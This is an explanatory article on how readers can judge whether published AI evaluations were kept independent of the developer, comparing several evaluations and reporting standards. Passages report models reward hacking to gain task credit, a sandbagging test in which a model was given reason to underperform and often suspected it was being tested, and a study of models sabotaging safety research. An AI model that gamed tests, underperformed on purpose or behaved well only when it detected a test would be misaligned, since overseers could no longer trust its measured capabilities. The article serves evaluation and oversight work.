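Readers of a published evaluation rarely see the contract, the log of runs or the commitments behind it. They have the report, or a paragraph about it in a system card, and must work out from the wording how much the developer could have influenced the result.

### Nine questions to ask

The questions below follow the order of an evaluation. The sample sentences are invented.

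| Question | Wording that answers it | Wording that only seems to |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | "Six chemists with no ties to the developer wrote the 300 prompts." | "We used a new benchmark." |
| Who drew them? | "We drew 200 of the 1,000 prompts, using a public lottery number as the seed." | "We tested a representative sample." |
| When? | "We fixed the list on 3 May and began the first run on 5 May." | "We followed a standard protocol." |
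| Who could see them? | "The developer's servers received the prompts, and it agreed not to store them." | "The test set is private." |
| Who ran the model? | "Our staff ran every prompt on the version released on 2 June." | "We worked closely with the developer." |
| Who scored the outputs? | "Two of our staff scored every answer, and a third settled disagreements." | "Experts graded the answers." |
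| Did the scorers know the source? | "Scorers saw random labels. They guessed the right model 27% of the time, against 25% by chance." | "This was a double-blind evaluation." |
| Who could remove cases? | "We dropped six cases under rule 4. The appendix gives the result with and without them." | "We excluded invalid cases." |
| Who approved the text? | "The developer could request redactions but could not block publication." | "The developer checked this report for accuracy." |

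Every sentence in the right-hand column could appear in the report of a sound evaluation or a poor one. A "private" test set may be hidden from the public while the developer holds a copy, as OpenAI did for most of FrontierMath. The experts who graded the answers may work for the developer. A developer that checks a report for accuracy may also be able to stop its publication.

System cards often reduce outside tests to brief summaries. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, states that external testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That sentence identifies the tester, but not who chose the cases or who scored them. "Consistent with" is also a weak claim. Finding no failures in 20 cases is consistent with a failure rate of 1%, but a model that fails 10% of the time would produce the same result about one time in eight.

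Headings can give a similar impression of independence. The contents list of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate entries for outside cyber evaluations by Irregular, a security company, and by the American and British government institutes. These entries show who took part. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, the sections on testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs together take up about four pages. Readers who need details should look for the evaluator's own report.

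Readers can't answer any of the nine questions from a margin of error either. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from AAIMES, the international evaluation network that published the guide to automated evaluations. A model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval shows how much the score might vary with another set of similar questions. If the developer picked 100 easy questions, the interval describes performance on easy questions, and it will be just as narrow.

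Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some information. The Canadian institute lists dangerous technical content, methods for getting around safeguards, and test sets that could leak into training data. It would share more with trusted bodies such as governments, and give developers the detailed findings they need to fix a problem. But an evaluator can answer all nine questions without revealing any prompts, so security is seldom a reason to leave out who chose the test cases.

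When an answer is missing, the reader can ask which way the gap would bias the result. If a developer may have removed cases from a test of dangerous capabilities, the true risk is more likely to be higher than the published figure than lower. On a public ranking of coding ability, the same gap suggests that the published score is too high. The answers also can't be added up into a total, because eight good ones don't make a failure rate reliable if the developer picked the prompts.

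### Five evaluations compared

The next table applies the first seven questions to five evaluations. The first three rows are based on OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations, which describes each test briefly and links to the evaluator's report. The last two are based on accounts by the people who ran the Gemini enclave pilot and K-Bench. "Yes" means the account shows that the developer didn't do the job or, in the last column, that the scorers didn't know the source.

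| Evaluation | Developer did not write the cases | Developer did not draw them | Cases fixed before the scores were known | Cases hidden from the developer | Evaluator ran the model | Developer did not score | Scorers did not know the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, safeguards of GPT-5.5 | Partly | No | Not stated | No | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apollo Research, sandbagging by GPT-5.5 | Partly | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Partly | Not stated |
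| METR, time horizon of GPT-5.4 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Partly | Not stated |
| AVERI, enclave pilot with Gemini | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| K-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The first three rows have gaps because OpenAI's descriptions leave out details, which the evaluators' own reports may well supply. OpenAI was using these tests to illustrate points about software set-ups and common errors, so it didn't need to describe every step. Still, someone who read only the playbook couldn't tell whether any of the scoring was blind. K-Bench does best overall, but two of its three judges were also among the models being evaluated, and nobody checked whether the judges could recognise the models.

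In the Apollo row, one test produced two results that need different safeguards. Apollo tested for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, by giving GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove the capability or block the model's release. According to OpenAI, the model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. When a test is scored against an answer key, it hardly matters whether the scorer knows which model is being tested.

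Apollo also examined the model's written reasoning. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples with this incentive and in none of the comparison samples. A person or another model had to decide what counts as a moderate sign, and expectations can influence that judgement. Preventing this would require keeping the scorer unaware of which samples contained the incentive. Hiding the model's name wouldn't help, since GPT-5.5 wrote all the reasoning.

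That is difficult to arrange, because the reasoning itself may mention the threatened consequences. A second scorer could read the reasoning in random order with the evaluator's instructions removed, though some samples would still reveal which instructions the model had received. A few lenient judgments couldn't produce a 52-point gap. But the exact figure matters, because a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason. Looking only at the other 48% of samples would help somewhat, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

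The METR row shows how much a result can depend on who can remove or reclassify cases, the subject of the eighth question. GPT-5.4's successes at first suggested a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Once METR disallowed those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

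OpenAI reports both figures, which is good practice, and recommends that evaluators explain which successes they disqualified and why. Its short account doesn't identify the reviewers or give the number of runs they reclassified. Readers would also want to know whether METR reviewed other models' successes as thoroughly, since reviewing one model more strictly would make it look less capable than its rivals. The lower figure is also more reassuring for a developer whose model might be dangerous, so it matters that METR made the decision.

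None of the three descriptions in the playbook covers the ninth question, who approved the evaluator's text. An answer can be short, as in METR's note about OpenAI's approval of its GPT-5.6 Sol summary.

### What the reporting standards ask for

If evaluators all used the same reporting form, readers wouldn't have to hunt for these answers. Several organisations have proposed forms or guidance. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed one, built from 730 recommendations in 52 earlier papers. The table compares it with four others on three of the points that matter most for separation.

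| Standard | Origin of the cases | Holdouts | Blind scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook (May 2026) | Partly: what the tasks test, but not who wrote or drew them | Partly: prefers private or new tasks | No |
| The international network's best practice (July 2026) | Partly: how the makers of a benchmark built and validated it | Yes: a separate set for the final run | No |
| The Canadian institute's guidance | Partly: what is in the data, when it was created and whether it is public | Yes: some data kept from release | No |
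| Evaluation Cards | Yes: who built and ran the test, where the items came from and how they were selected | Yes: how the data are divided, and controls on revisions | No separate heading, though it covers the training and quality control of judges |
| Eval Factsheets | Yes: who made the evaluation and where its inputs came from | Yes: the size of the private set, who has access and how often it changes | No |

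Blind scoring is the clearest omission from the five standards, though all of them deal with scoring in some form. The International Network wants evaluators to check a judge model against human judgements and look for bias. In its Canadian guidance, the AAIMES Network asks for the judge's instructions and the extent of human checking. Bordes and colleagues include agreement between scorers, and their sample form for MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversation, records that the evaluators swapped the order of the two answers to control for position. But neither measure hides the source's name from the scorers. A form could cover blinding with two short questions, one on what the scorers knew about the source and one on how anyone checked.

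The standards use the word "holdout" for two different protections. The International Network is mainly concerned with evaluators who adjust their own prompts and settings until a model does well. It recommends dividing the cases into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. With the bank of 1,000 prompts from the earlier example, an evaluator might use 5 for exploration, 745 for tuning and 250 for the published score. The proportions are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large bank could tune on a much smaller share.

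This division keeps the evaluator from fitting its method to the cases that count, but it doesn't hide those cases from the developer, who could have trained on all 1,000. To address that second problem, the AAIMES Network's Canadian guidance recommends that evaluators keep part of a test set private. It explains that developers can use published cases to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators have to withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially. A report that mentions only "a held-out set" could be referring to either protection.

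The standards also differ in what they ask about the parties' interests. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Reuel and colleagues ask separately who built the evaluation and who ran it. OpenAI's list requires details about the claim, the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods used to draw out performance and the checks on validity. These are all useful, and the emphasis on the claim is a strength, but a developer could supply every case and veto the text without either fact appearing in a report that followed the list. OpenAI is a developer, and Bordes and colleagues all work for Meta. These affiliations may not have influenced what their standards leave out, but they are a good reason for evaluators and their readers to help write the next versions.

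The International Network comes closest to protecting the wording of the report. In its description of preregistration, evaluators write and approve a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model. Because most of the wording is settled in advance, a developer that later objected to a sentence would have to explain what had changed.

Reuel and colleagues applied their form to a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The typical benchmark had information for only 10.7% of the fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other party's result to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale about half the time. Some fields may be blank because the database relies partly on a language model to extract details from published documents.

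To avoid burdening evaluators, Reuel and colleagues limit the live version of their form to items that are likely to appear in published documents, and leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistrations. This makes the form easier to adopt, but readers will often have to find another document to learn who drew the cases and when. The database also labels each result as first-party, third-party or collaborative. These labels help, but a third party that reran a developer's hand-picked prompts could get the same label as one that drew its own.

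Even a completed form can mislead readers. In their MT-Bench example, Bordes and colleagues list 80 questions but describe the design as a continuous arena with periodic updates. That description fits MT-Bench's sister project, Chatbot Arena, much better. A reader who relied on it would think the questions were harder to train on than they are, so it is worth checking at least one entry against the evaluator's own report.

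### When incomplete separation is acceptable

Some useful evaluations can't keep every role apart, and others don't need to. The published claim has to match what the evaluator actually did.

Exploratory red teaming is the clearest case of choosing test cases with full knowledge of earlier results. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, and they choose each prompt based on the last answer. This helps them discover new attacks, but it makes the prompts unsuitable for estimating a failure rate. Suppose a team tries 400 prompts in a week and 12 of them produce harmful instructions. The team can report that it found a way around the safeguards and how long that took. It shouldn't report a failure rate of 3%, because the 400 prompts include dead ends, near-copies of one another and repeated use of whatever had just worked.

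To measure an attack's success rate, the team can stop improving the attack and give it to someone else, who tries it on 250 fresh prompts drawn from a known list. If the attack works on 150 of them, its success rate on that list is about 60%, give or take six percentage points. OpenAI also recommends reporting the cost of each success where possible. An attack that works only 2% of the time at $3 an attempt costs an average of $150 per success, which many attackers could afford.

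A search that finds nothing supports a much weaker claim. If five specialists spent 20 hours each and found no way around the safeguards, the report can fairly say so, provided it also describes their skills and tools. That result doesn't show that the safeguards are robust, because the specialists may have missed an attack that another team would find on the first day, and the developer may have chosen specialists who don't know the latest methods.

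Checks of a developer's own method need even less separation, because the evaluator is checking the developer's choices. The evaluator should then claim only that the developer calculated its figure correctly, not that the figure is right for the model's customers. The evaluator should also report who picked the tests to rerun.

Developer-supplied cases can also be good enough when the result is unfavourable, as in the UK AI Security Institute's attack on GPT-5.5, but the claim has to be limited to those cases. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) has a related limit, even though the Institute developed the methods itself. The study tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Good behaviour is evidence about those scenarios. How far it extends to real research depends partly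 on whether the models could tell the simulation from real research, which the study also examined.

A small budget is another legitimate reason to combine the roles. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French evaluation institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first which decision the work will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with light tests to see whether there is anything to investigate. One person could reasonably write the prompts, run them and score the answers for these first tests. If those results later appear in a system card as evidence that a model is safe to release, the evaluation needs to be repeated with the roles separated.

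OpenAI offers a good pattern for narrowing a claim, although it applies it to computing budgets. When a model is still improving as its budget grows, OpenAI wants the score described as performance under that set-up and budget, and not as the limit of what the model can do. The same pattern works for separation:

| What was missing | Claim that is too broad | Claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
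| The developer chose the prompts | "The model fails 2% of harmful requests." | "The model failed 2% of the 200 requests that the developer supplied." |
| The developer could see the prompts beforehand | "The model can solve unfamiliar problems." | "The model solved 70% of these problems, which its developer had already seen." |
| Scorers knew which model they were judging | "Model A writes better answers than model B." | "Scorers who knew the models' names preferred model A." |
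| The developer could block publication | "Outside evaluators found no serious problems." | "The one report that the developer approved describes no serious problems." |

The qualification belongs in the same sentence as the number, because other people will repeat that sentence without the appendix. Narrowing the claim isn't enough when a decision depends on the broader one. If a regulator requires a failure rate below 7% among all users, a result for the developer's own 200 prompts can't show whether the system meets that requirement, however carefully the evaluator describes it.
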